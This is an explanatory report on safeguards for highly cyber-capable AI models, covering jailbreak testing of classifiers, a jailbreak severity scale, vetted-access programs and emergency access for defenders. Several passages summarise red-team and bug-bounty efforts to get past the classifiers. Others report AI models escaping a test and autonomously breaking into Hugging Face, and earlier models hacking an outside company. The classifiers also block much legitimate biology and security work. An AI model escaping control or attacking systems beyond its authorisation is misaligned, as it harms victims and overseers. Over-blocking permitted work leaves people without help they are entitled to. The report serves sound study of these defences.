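Anthropic first tested whether the classifiers detect undisguised hacking. It ran Fable 5 on cyber evaluations in a mode that blocked answers instead of passing the requests to Opus 4.8, and the model made no progress. On ExploitBench, which is built on flaws in the Chrome browser, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts. They did so after 27 turns on average, so Fable 5 had usually begun the task before it was blocked. Without the classifiers, a model with the same weights exploited more than half of the 41 flaws to take full control. When flagged requests were passed to Opus 4.8 instead of blocked, Fable 5's cyber performance was nearly identical to Opus 4.8's.

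Real attackers disguise what they want, so Anthropic had outsiders try to get past the safeguards before the release. In some cases, the outsiders tested Opus 4.8 as a stand-in for Fable 5, with nearly the same safeguards.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 stand-in | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one of the simpler tasks |
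| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 stand-in | Five days to adapt an earlier jailbreak, then about five more on another method | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single hacking questions, and some steps of longer attacks |

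At launch, the company said that more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing had produced no universal jailbreak. Most of those hours apparently went into the public contest, which used a stand-in model instead of Fable 5. The probe is specific to each model, so the stand-in's defenses were similar but not identical to Fable 5's. Contestants also had no access to the programming interface, so they could not run heavily automated attacks.

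The UK institute's result is more worrying. Its testers needed only a few hours to get answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. With about two more days of work, they sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of an attack in a row. When the model was released, they could not yet reliably get it to complete a long task, but they were still trying. The institute cautioned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks as it went.

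Another outside partner, which Anthropic does not name, tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks with single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. Together with the UK institute's work, this suggests that the safeguards stop people who use known jailbreaks and slow down specialists who can invent new ones.

Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 trained to help with any request. The attacker had up to 400 turns to make a target model complete a short hacking task. It succeeded on 73% of the tasks against the ordinary Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. Many of the tasks are simple, some no harder than encrypting files on another computer. Since even mild requests mostly failed against Fable 5, the result suggests that it blocks a broad range of hacking requests, but the test covers only one kind of attacker.

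The company expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and hoped to notice and repair a breach before anyone could use it on a large scale. That plan depends on the stored conversations and later checks as much as on the classifiers. Trajectory Labs tested Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours with more than 6,500 requests and did not find a universal jailbreak or get a complete exploit from the model alone.

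Anthropic also acknowledges that a highly sophisticated state attacker who made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights.

### The cost to legitimate users

When the safeguards trigger, Opus 4.8 takes over. Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

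That number alone does not show how many of the 5,000 were harmless. If 50 of the 100,000 sessions were malicious and the classifiers caught them all, 4,950 of the diverted sessions, or 99%, were legitimate. If 1,000 were malicious and all were caught, 80% of the diverted sessions were legitimate. The classifiers could also have missed every malicious session, in which case all 5,000 diverted sessions were harmless. Telling these cases apart would require reviewing a sample of both diverted and undiverted sessions. Many would still be hard to label, because a request to test a network's defenses is legitimate or criminal depending on who owns the network.

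The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Mowshowitz gives a fallback rate of 42% on Frontier-Bench, a test that includes difficult software engineering. Fable 5's published score on that test therefore combines two models' work and probably understates what Fable 5 could do without the classifiers.

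Ordinary tests of excessive caution can miss this drawback. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 without a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), the model refused only 0.01% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. But a diverted request usually still gets an answer, so a test that counts refusals would presumably miss the diversion.

Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports complaints that the guardrails made Fable 5 less useful for coding, cybersecurity, some biological research and AI development. The problem at first got worse for coding when Anthropic added a classifier in late June to stop one reported jailbreak. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

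*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defends occasional fallback to Opus on the grounds that Anthropic would not have released the new model without the block, so users would otherwise have had to use Opus for every request. This is a good argument for most users, who got a stronger model nearly all the time. It offers little to biologists and security testers, whose requests often fell back to Opus 4.8.

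At launch, Fable 5 was least useful to biologists because it diverted most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of weapons questions, but after testing Mythos 5 it was unsure that this was enough. In one test, biologists paired with AI specialists had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops against an engineered fungus. Two of the three pairs with a generalist biologist produced better plans than all three pairs with a specialist in plant disease. A model that can make up for missing expertise in this way could also help a weapons program.

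Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company began with such a broad block. A precise classifier takes many rounds of adjustment, and waiting for one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. After the launch, staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. The update of 7 August cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests, mainly by letting through everyday questions about health and education. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. If that check was sound, most of the earlier biology fallbacks were for requests the company now considers safe for Fable 5 to answer.

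Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic concedes that this leaves Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Better classifiers may not fix this, because legitimate work can require the same steps as dangerous work. Making a live vaccine, for instance, requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

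For hacking, the main reduction in blocking came with a different model. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic expected Opus 5's cyber classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. On Frontier-Bench, the intervention rate fell from 42% to 5%. Opus 5 is worse than Mythos 5 at writing exploits, so Anthropic could allow it to do more, including searching source code for flaws. The drop therefore reflects looser rules as well as any gain in accuracy. It does not mean that 85% of Fable 5's cyber blocks were mistakes, and it is not comparable with the matching figure for the biology update.

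Mowshowitz asked why Anthropic could not apply the improvement to Fable as well. Anthropic partly did so in September with Fable 5.1, which allows searches of source code and blocks much less defensive coding than Fable 5 did. Fable 5.1's classifiers still trigger more often than Opus 5's because Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable, the stronger model.

### Grading a jailbreak

Developers and governments have no agreed way to tell a minor jailbreak from a dangerous one. This caused problems in June, when a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor led to a government order and the suspension of both models. Anthropic then began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. The draft it published in July scores a cyber jailbreak on four points.

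- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. It scores highest if the output matches a domain expert's work or greatly speeds up experts.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks that the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one flaw scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
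- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that a trusted tester keeps secret gets zero.

The four scores add up to a provisional Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Assessors may raise the provisional level, for instance when the developer has no quick fix, but may not lower it.

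Anthropic illustrates the first score with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before anyone else knew about it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today, because every security scanner detects the flaw. The scale therefore measures what a jailbreak adds to what is already available, so a jailbreak's rating falls as other public models improve. Assessors must therefore try the same task on other models before they can give a score, which takes time in an emergency.

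Anthropic still labels the published version an early draft, and it covers only hacking, but the company has begun to use the draft's terms. In September it described the same four points in the system card for Fable 5.1, and reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. That statement covers only the top level of the scale and does not give the number of jailbreaks that would rate as high or medium.

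## Who is admitted to the restricted capability, and on what conditions?

A developer that uses classifiers to restrict a model also has to decide which users to loosen them for. In February 2026 OpenAI opened a program that took applications from individuals and checked their identity. In April Anthropic chose a short list of organizations itself. Their approaches have since become more similar. Anthropic now takes applications from individuals, and OpenAI limits its strongest hacking model to a small number of customers that it approves separately.

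### Project Glasswing

Glasswing started with about 50 members, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, and Anthropic announced about 150 more on 2 June. Reuters' *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026) reports that each member had to meet security requirements before using Mythos Preview. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the new members included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. The Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

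Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic described the kinds of organization it had added but declined to name them. Outsiders therefore can't check how consistently it chose. Choosing members by hand is also hard to scale. Glasswing took two months to reach about 200 members, and Anthropic has hundreds of thousands of users in mind.

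Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran the Cyber Verification Program, which took applications from security teams. It had one access level and loosened the cyber safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models, but did not include Mythos. On 6 October Anthropic divided the program into three tiers and added Mythos 5.1 to all of them. The new program also absorbed Glasswing, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum.

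### The three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program

Programmers who only want to review code or repair known flaws don't need Anthropic's program, because they can do that with the public models. The lowest tier, Defense Access, is for people who regularly do security work. Red Team Access is for penetration testers and red teams, who attack an organization's systems with its permission to find weaknesses. Specialized Access is for the few teams that test systems such as power grids, aircraft software and transfers between banks. The table summarizes the terms in *Cyber Verification Program*, the company's guide for applicants.

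| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits, building attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
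| Proof required | Identity or business registration, and a description of the work | Also a record of security testing | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
| User limit | None by default for organizations | 75 | 25 |
| Account security | Multi-factor sign-in, and access keys replaced every seven days | Also phishing-resistant sign-in, company accounts and devices, controls on outgoing network traffic, background checks | Also single sign-on, and malware protection on managed devices |
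| Data retention | Required unless exempt | Required unless exempt | Required unless exempt |

Suppose a hospital's security team wants to use Mythos 5.1 to analyse malware found on the hospital's network. To apply for Defense Access, an administrator gives the hospital's legal name, address and registration number, describes what the team does, and attests that the accounts meet the security requirements.

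If the hospital also wants its red team to try breaking into the network, it needs Red Team Access, for which Anthropic requires much more. The hospital has to show that it has an established security program, for instance with a certificate for a recognized standard or a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws) that has run for at least a year. It has to name the team and its lead, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also has to show that the team is competent, using professional certifications, public research or a redacted test report.

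Many hospitals would hire a testing firm instead. The firm has to apply in its own name and get separate approval to use the model for clients. If that approval is for a managed service, the hospital receives only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Nobody at the hospital can prompt the model or see its raw output.

An established testing firm can qualify with a single piece of evidence, such as an accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without such evidence needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a redacted document from recent client work. A company founded six months ago by experienced testers would presumably have to find and report a flaw before it could qualify.

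Anthropic thinks Defense Access suits most operators of critical infrastructure. Running such infrastructure does not qualify an organization for Specialized Access, the top tier, and Anthropic reviews every application for that tier in depth with the US government.

In every tier, Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it fails), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also forbids any request with a stated malicious purpose. Its general usage policy still applies, and Anthropic warns that its classifiers will sometimes block permitted work even for approved users.

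Approval covers only hacking. A drug company with Red Team Access would still have its virology questions blocked, because the biology safeguards stay on in every tier. It would need a separate exemption, like those Anthropic gave some users of earlier models from its biological weapons classifiers. OpenAI's cyber program also leaves its other safeguards in place. This separation makes sense because skill at testing networks is no evidence that a company can be trusted with a pathogen.

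### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started its program on 5 February 2026, alongside a new model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes it as a pilot based on identity and trust. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated process to face fewer blocks. Teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join a smaller, invitation-only program. Approved users still could not use the models to steal data, create or deploy malware, or run destructive or unauthorized tests.

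On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced that it would withhold Mythos Preview, OpenAI said it was expanding its trusted access program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse less security work and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and proposed clear, objective criteria such as identity checks, which the company could automate over time.

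Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* contrasted this with Anthropic's short list, and quoted OpenAI's Fouad Matin saying that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. The contrast was real for the lower tiers, but OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. It was not yet offering the model to US government agencies.

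The two companies also loosen their safeguards in different ways. Anthropic keeps the same model and adjusts the classifiers around it. OpenAI does this with its general models, but it also trains separate cyber models that refuse fewer requests. The next of these was GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI first gave to defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* says the company trained it mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. A June update also made it somewhat more capable, and it then scored 85.6% on CyberGym, against 81.8% for GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

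### Daybreak Blue and Red

On 10 August OpenAI reorganized the program into two tiers under the name Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around a general model for approved defensive work, but the model keeps the refusals it learned in training. Daybreak Red adds models OpenAI trained specifically for security work, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

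OpenAI measured the difference with a set of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting around a login. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with all its safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. Blue made almost no difference because the general model itself refuses nearly all of these requests. The test doesn't measure how much Blue helps with the defensive tasks it is meant for, such as investigating a break-in.

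It also measures only whether a model responds, not how well it does the work. In August, members of Red had mostly gained a model that refused fewer requests, since GPT-5.6-Cyber was not clearly more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known flaws into exploits on ExploitGym, but worse on ExploitBench under the standard limit of 300 turns. It was also worse at finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter, less detailed reports.

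OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model outperforms the general model GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra does not refuse. A security team without access now has to use a model that is less capable as well as one that refuses more often. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that OpenAI is starting with a small number of approved customers because of concern that malicious users could use the model to make cyberattacks much more powerful.

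Those customers all belong to Daybreak Red, but they also need a separate approval and face additional identity and account checks. The model checks in with OpenAI more often when someone asks it to do something high-risk. OpenAI also monitors the model for unprompted rule-breaking and trained it to stay within the systems a tester has specified, after some of OpenAI's earlier models hacked an outside company in the summer.

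OpenAI's current terms give each level of access a different set of models.

| | Who may apply | General models with looser safeguards | Special cyber models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | None | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | None |
| Daybreak Red | Organizations | Those in Blue, plus newer or stronger ones such as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

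In August OpenAI described both tiers as open to approved individuals. Individuals can no longer apply for Red, though a few may have it as an exception. An independent researcher can therefore get looser safeguards on GPT-6 Sol but not on OpenAI's strongest general models. The same researcher can apply to Anthropic for Defense Access, which includes Mythos. OpenAI was the more open of the two companies in April, but Anthropic is now more open to individuals who want to do defensive work with the strongest model. OpenAI says, however, that it is working on extending Astra's looser safeguards to the Blue tier.

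### Identity, purpose and monitoring

Anthropic and OpenAI both base their lower tiers on identity checks. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical passport, driving licence or identity card, and may ask for a live selfie. OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18, have a paid plan and verify their identity. These checks make users accountable and make it harder for banned users to return under another name. They reveal little about users' intentions, since a criminal with no record can pass.

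An identity check also loses its value if someone else takes over the account. OpenAI therefore requires individuals to have a physical security key, a small device that confirms each sign-in, and gave existing members until 1 October to get one. It turns off passwords and ordinary email recovery for these accounts, so a member who loses every key may be locked out permanently. Anthropic's Defense Access still accepts ordinary multi-factor sign-in, such as a code from a phone, which someone can be tricked into entering on a fake website. From 15 December it will require a sign-in method that resists this trick, and will no longer accept long-lived access keys.

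For the higher tiers, the companies rely more on evidence of purpose. A record of published flaws or years of client work takes effort to fake, and it shows that the applicant has a legitimate use for the capability. But it is little help in judging a particular request. If a testing firm asks the model to break into a network, the developer usually can't tell whether the network's owner has agreed, so it largely takes the firm's word. Both companies make users promise to attack only systems they are authorized to test, and Anthropic also makes in-house red teams confirm that someone approves each test in advance.

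Anthropic also relies on the applicant's own declaration for the background checks and device controls in its upper tiers. Its software enforces some other conditions directly. If an organization exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, for example, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

Of these checks, only monitoring can catch an approved user who later misbehaves. It mattered most in Glasswing, where Anthropic at first blocked nothing. The Cyber Verification Program still requires data retention by default so that staff can review conversations that automated systems flag. The program is mostly unavailable through Amazon's Bedrock service because Bedrock does not yet support this human review.

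The data retention requirement is awkward for banks and government agencies, which may have a strong claim to the capability. Anthropic lets organizations that already have an exemption use the program internally without retention. It is also preparing a system that would let eligible organizations keep the data in cloud storage they control. OpenAI warned in April that it might restrict its permissive models where it could not see how people used them, particularly on other companies' platforms. Customers who use GPT-6 Cyber without data retention must set up a separate arrangement called Private Safety Processing.

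### Do AI companies now decide which security firms can compete?

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* argued in June that the two companies had become a center of power in the security industry. Security firms, which used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models. Organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Axios also pointed out that selective access benefits the AI companies commercially, because it lets them sell a model they consider too dangerous for general release.

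OpenAI said in April that objective criteria should replace hand-picking. Anthropic moved in the same direction in October, when it published what each kind of applicant has to prepare. This approach is reasonable for the lower tiers, where a firm can check whether it meets the requirements, but it works less well at the top. OpenAI says it considers, among other things, an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", a criterion that requires judgment and probably favours large firms. It does at least say that a purchase or contract does not guarantee access.

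Firms that want to sell products built on these models need more than ordinary approval. OpenAI does not let Daybreak members use their access for customers, but it has a separate program for partners who can. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and Cloudflare among them. Partners use the model on their customers' behalf and do not give customers access to it. A small company shut out of the partner program may have to buy the capability from a larger competitor. Anthropic approves each service or product separately, and does not yet accept applications for products in which customers can prompt the model themselves.

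The AI companies also compete in this market. Anthropic's Claude Security and OpenAI's Codex Security both search customers' code for flaws and suggest repairs. On 21 August, Claude Security began using Mythos 5 for its scans, while Anthropic's partners were still building the model into their own tools. The developer has a conflict of interest even if it publishes its admission criteria, because it decides when its competitors get the model and what they may build with it.

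### Small teams and defenders abroad

Volunteers who maintain open-source software often work without a company or a security budget, although much of the world's software depends on their code. They can apply for Defense Access or Daybreak Blue as individuals, but the higher tiers are closed to them.

Anthropic has mainly responded by giving people the results of the model's work without access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer a model directly. A user who can receive only a suggested patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to misuse the model. In Claude Security, for example, the customer selects code for Mythos 5 to scan, and the model returns each flaw it finds with a severity rating and a suggested repair, which a person has to approve.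 The customer cannot ask the model to write an exploit for a flaw it has found.

This makes the capability available to many people who would never pass the vetting for a red team. It is less useful to a maintainer who has to investigate something the tool was not designed for, such as how an intruder got in. At first, the Mythos scans were also available only to customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan, which few volunteers have.

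Anthropic has tried to fill that gap with money and free services. In August it announced a fund of $35 million in credits for organizations that help secure open-source projects. In October it added free regular scans for open-source projects and a program that sends engineers to operators of critical infrastructure (*Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission*, 2026). OpenAI had committed $10 million in credits in February. Credits pay for model use, but a project with two volunteers may have a greater need for people who can check the reports and repair the code.

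Defenders outside the United States have had less access than American ones. Glasswing's expansion in June reached organizations in at least 15 countries. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists 14 of them, citing the Financial Times, and describes them as friendly to the United States. The incomplete list includes Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, but no country in Africa or Latin America. Unequal access may matter less for widely used software, since a repair protects users everywhere, whoever finds the flaw, but such repairs don't help an organization whose own software or network is weak.

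According to the Korean forum post, only certain verified American organizations could use Mythos 5.1 before the October change. Organizations elsewhere can now apply through the tiers. Anthropic had already said in its statement on the June expansion that it meant to keep adding members overseas. But the US government helps review applications for Specialized Access, the top tier. A foreign grid operator that wants this access for its red team would presumably have to let American officials learn how it plans to attack its own grid, which some governments may not accept.

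### The dispute over Daybreak data

In late October OpenAI began telling Daybreak Blue members that it would soon use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, including their safeguards against cyber misuse. CyberScoop reports that the change was to take effect at the end of November and apply even to users who had opted out of data sharing. Members objected angrily. Some feared that OpenAI would use their work to train models that would compete with their businesses.

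The worry is understandable, because a researcher's sessions can contain methods that took years to develop and flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Members also had little bargaining power, since leaving the program would mean losing the looser safeguards they needed for their work.

Matin, by then OpenAI's safety lead, told CyberScoop that the company had since clarified the notice to customers, and that they could still opt out of having their Daybreak use train its models. He said OpenAI wanted the data to prevent abuse, because members of a trusted access program often do higher-risk work. The original notice had given a much broader purpose, improving models in general. Under the clarified policy, which is close to Anthropic's for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, OpenAI may still use the work of members who opt out of training to look for misuse.

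## Would the capability be available in time in an emergency?

A security team that applies for a restricted model during an attack has to wait for approval while the intruder keeps working. A team that enrolled beforehand can start at once, unless someone has since closed access. In June 2026 the US government imposed controls that led Anthropic to shut off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and users went without Fable 5 for 19 days.

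### How fast attackers move

After a software maker publishes a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program, work out which flaw the patch fixes, and attack machines that don't have it yet. This used to take experts weeks. The WannaCry ransomware struck 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant patch in 2017 (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*). In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 such flaws took a month or more to exploit.

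Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much AI shortens this. They tested Mythos Preview on 18 repairs for the part of the Firefox browser that runs the code in web pages, and 21 for the Windows kernel. The model could see source code for Firefox but only the compiled programs for Windows.

| | Firefox, 18 repairs | Windows kernel, 21 repairs |
|---|---|---|
| First crash | 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
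| Flaws the model could trigger | 14, in about 3 hours | 18, within 6 hours |
| Working exploits | 8, in about 12 hours | 8, in about 18 hours |
| How long users wait for the repair | Median of 19 days from public fix to release | 7 days to reach 90% of devices, forced restart on day 11 |

The 18-hour figure comes from SecurityWeek. The 31-minute figure is how long Mythos took to make Windows crash. It became the best known partly because Axios described it as the time Mythos needed to write an exploit. A crash proves that an attacker has found the flaw and can trigger it, but it doesn't give control of the machine. The 31 minutes also excludes the automated analysis of the Windows files that the researchers ran beforehand, which took about two hours for the whole set. The eight working Windows exploits did give full control, and cost about $2,000 each.

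A real attack would take at least this long. Each time is the fastest of three attempts, so an attacker would have to run dozens of attempts side by side to match these times. The Windows flaws help only someone who can already run programs on the machine, and the Firefox test left out the rest of the browser. An attacker would also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

In June the danger also depended on who had access to Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8, the best public Claude model in the test, built two Firefox exploits and no complete Windows exploit, even with its safeguards off. That result is less reassuring now that anyone can download a model that writes exploits as well as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

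Installing patches quickly is the best defense against this kind of attack, and a hospital can do that without a restricted model. It can't safely delay even the patches that look least urgent. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them. A restricted model would be more useful for protecting equipment that is slow to update, such as medical devices whose software only the manufacturer can change, or for dealing with an intruder who is already inside the network.

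### Locked out during an attack

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, had to deal with an intruder in July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and keys, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. OpenAI later confirmed that the agent ran on OpenAI models that had escaped from a test.

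The security team wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions. The team first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model there also kept the stolen passwords in the log from leaving the company.

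Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that open models let the team work "without asking anyone's permission" (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026). Delangue's business depends on open models, but the company's own disclosure said the incident was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advised defenders to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before they need it. A small hospital may lack the hardware and staff to follow that advice.

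SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* quotes Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, on the incident. She argued that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way around the safeguards. She overstated the case, because OpenAI had been accepting applications for looser safeguards since February. But a team that had not applied before an attack was in much the position she described.

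### A hospital inside the program and one outside it

Anthropic now publishes target times for deciding on applications to its Cyber Verification Program. The target is two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, where high demand is causing delays. Specialized Access has no target. Approved customers who use Claude through an outside cloud provider wait about five more business days for Mythos.

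If a hospital already has Defense Access, which covers responding to break-ins, its security team can give Mythos 5.1 the logs soon after discovering an intruder in its network. The hospital can also add staff without a new application. However, on most business products an administrator has to assign the access to a role or workspace after approval, and a hospital that never did this would have to do it during the attack.

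A hospital that applies for Defense Access that Monday would wait longer, even if Anthropic meets its targets.

| | Already enrolled | Applies on Monday, uses Claude directly | Applies on Monday, uses a cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| First application approved | Monday, week 1 | Wednesday, week 1 | Wednesday, week 2 |
| First application rejected, second approved | Does not apply | Friday, week 2 | Friday, week 3 |

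Access comes much later in the second row because a rejected applicant must wait seven days before trying again. A simple mistake, such as applying from the wrong account, can cause a rejection, and applicants cannot edit an application after submitting it. The wait could be even longer if an attack is discovered on a Friday evening, since Anthropic does not say whether its two-day target includes weekends.

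Two days is fast for vetting, but the intruder at Hugging Face needed only a weekend. The slower Red Team target matters less here, because the hospital doesn't need to attack anything to investigate a break-in. If it applies for the Red Team tier and qualifies for Defense Access, the lower tier, it gets that access while Anthropic reviews the rest.

While it waits, the unenrolled hospital could hire a security firm that Anthropic has already approved to work for clients. A firm without that approval would have to get it first, and the target for that step alone is about a week. The hospital could also use the public models. Anthropic has loosened their classifiers for defensive work since July, but it is unclear whether they would let through a log like Hugging Face's.

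Enrolling in advance requires a paid plan, some paperwork and basic account security. The wait will therefore mostly affect organizations that didn't know they would need the program, which probably have the smallest security teams.

### Is there an emergency route?

Many hospital record systems have a "break-glass" procedure that lets a doctor open a patient's file without the usual permission in an emergency and records the event for later review. A similar scheme for AI could loosen a model's safeguards within minutes for an organization under attack, with a review afterwards of how the organization used the model. Anthropic's guide for applicants describes no such route and sets the same targets for a hospital under attack as for one planning ahead.

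Emergency access would be risky because attackers could pose as a hospital under attack, and staff would have little time to check. Verifying organizations beforehand and giving them access only when they report an attack would reduce that risk, but an intruder who had taken over a hospital's accounts could still make the report.

Anthropic has publicly done more to prepare for tightening its safeguards quickly than for loosening them quickly. In its account of the June suspension, Anthropic said it was creating a team to monitor key channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It also promised to begin deploying countermeasures immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

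### Putting back a removed capability

When classifiers restrict a capability, vetting accounts for most of the wait for access. If the developer has removed the capability from the model, engineers also have to restore it, and how long that takes depends on what the developer kept.

After unlearning or localization, the developer may only have to load the original model or the missing module onto servers. After data filtering, it would have to train the model on the missing material, which took Maiwald and colleagues less than a day for their largest protein model. Retraining a leading model from scratch on unfiltered data would take weeks or months.

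The removal studies by Maiwald, Roland, O'Brien and their colleagues did not measure how long a developer would take to restore a removed skill in a leading model, test the result and offer it to customers. Even a day of retraining would be too slow for a hospital in the middle of an attack. A developer that wants a removed capability to be available in emergencies would therefore have to keep an intact version of the model ready, guard it and vet its users, as it would with any restricted model.

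### Two presidential orders

In early June 2026 President Trump signed two documents meant to speed up access. The first, the 2 June executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Department of Homeland Security 30 days to issue directives and guidance. These were partly meant to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most cyber-capable AI models "where appropriate". The order set no limit on how long a hospital under attack could be made to wait for access.

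Under the same order, officials were to design a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The government would also help choose those partners. The government's early access could delay defenders outside government by a month if the developer would otherwise have given them access immediately. Under the order, these provisions could not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing of new models.

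The second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), covers the armed forces, intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. Trump directed them on 5 June to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay". They must also ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system their staff depend on, or materially change it without government approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, but they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

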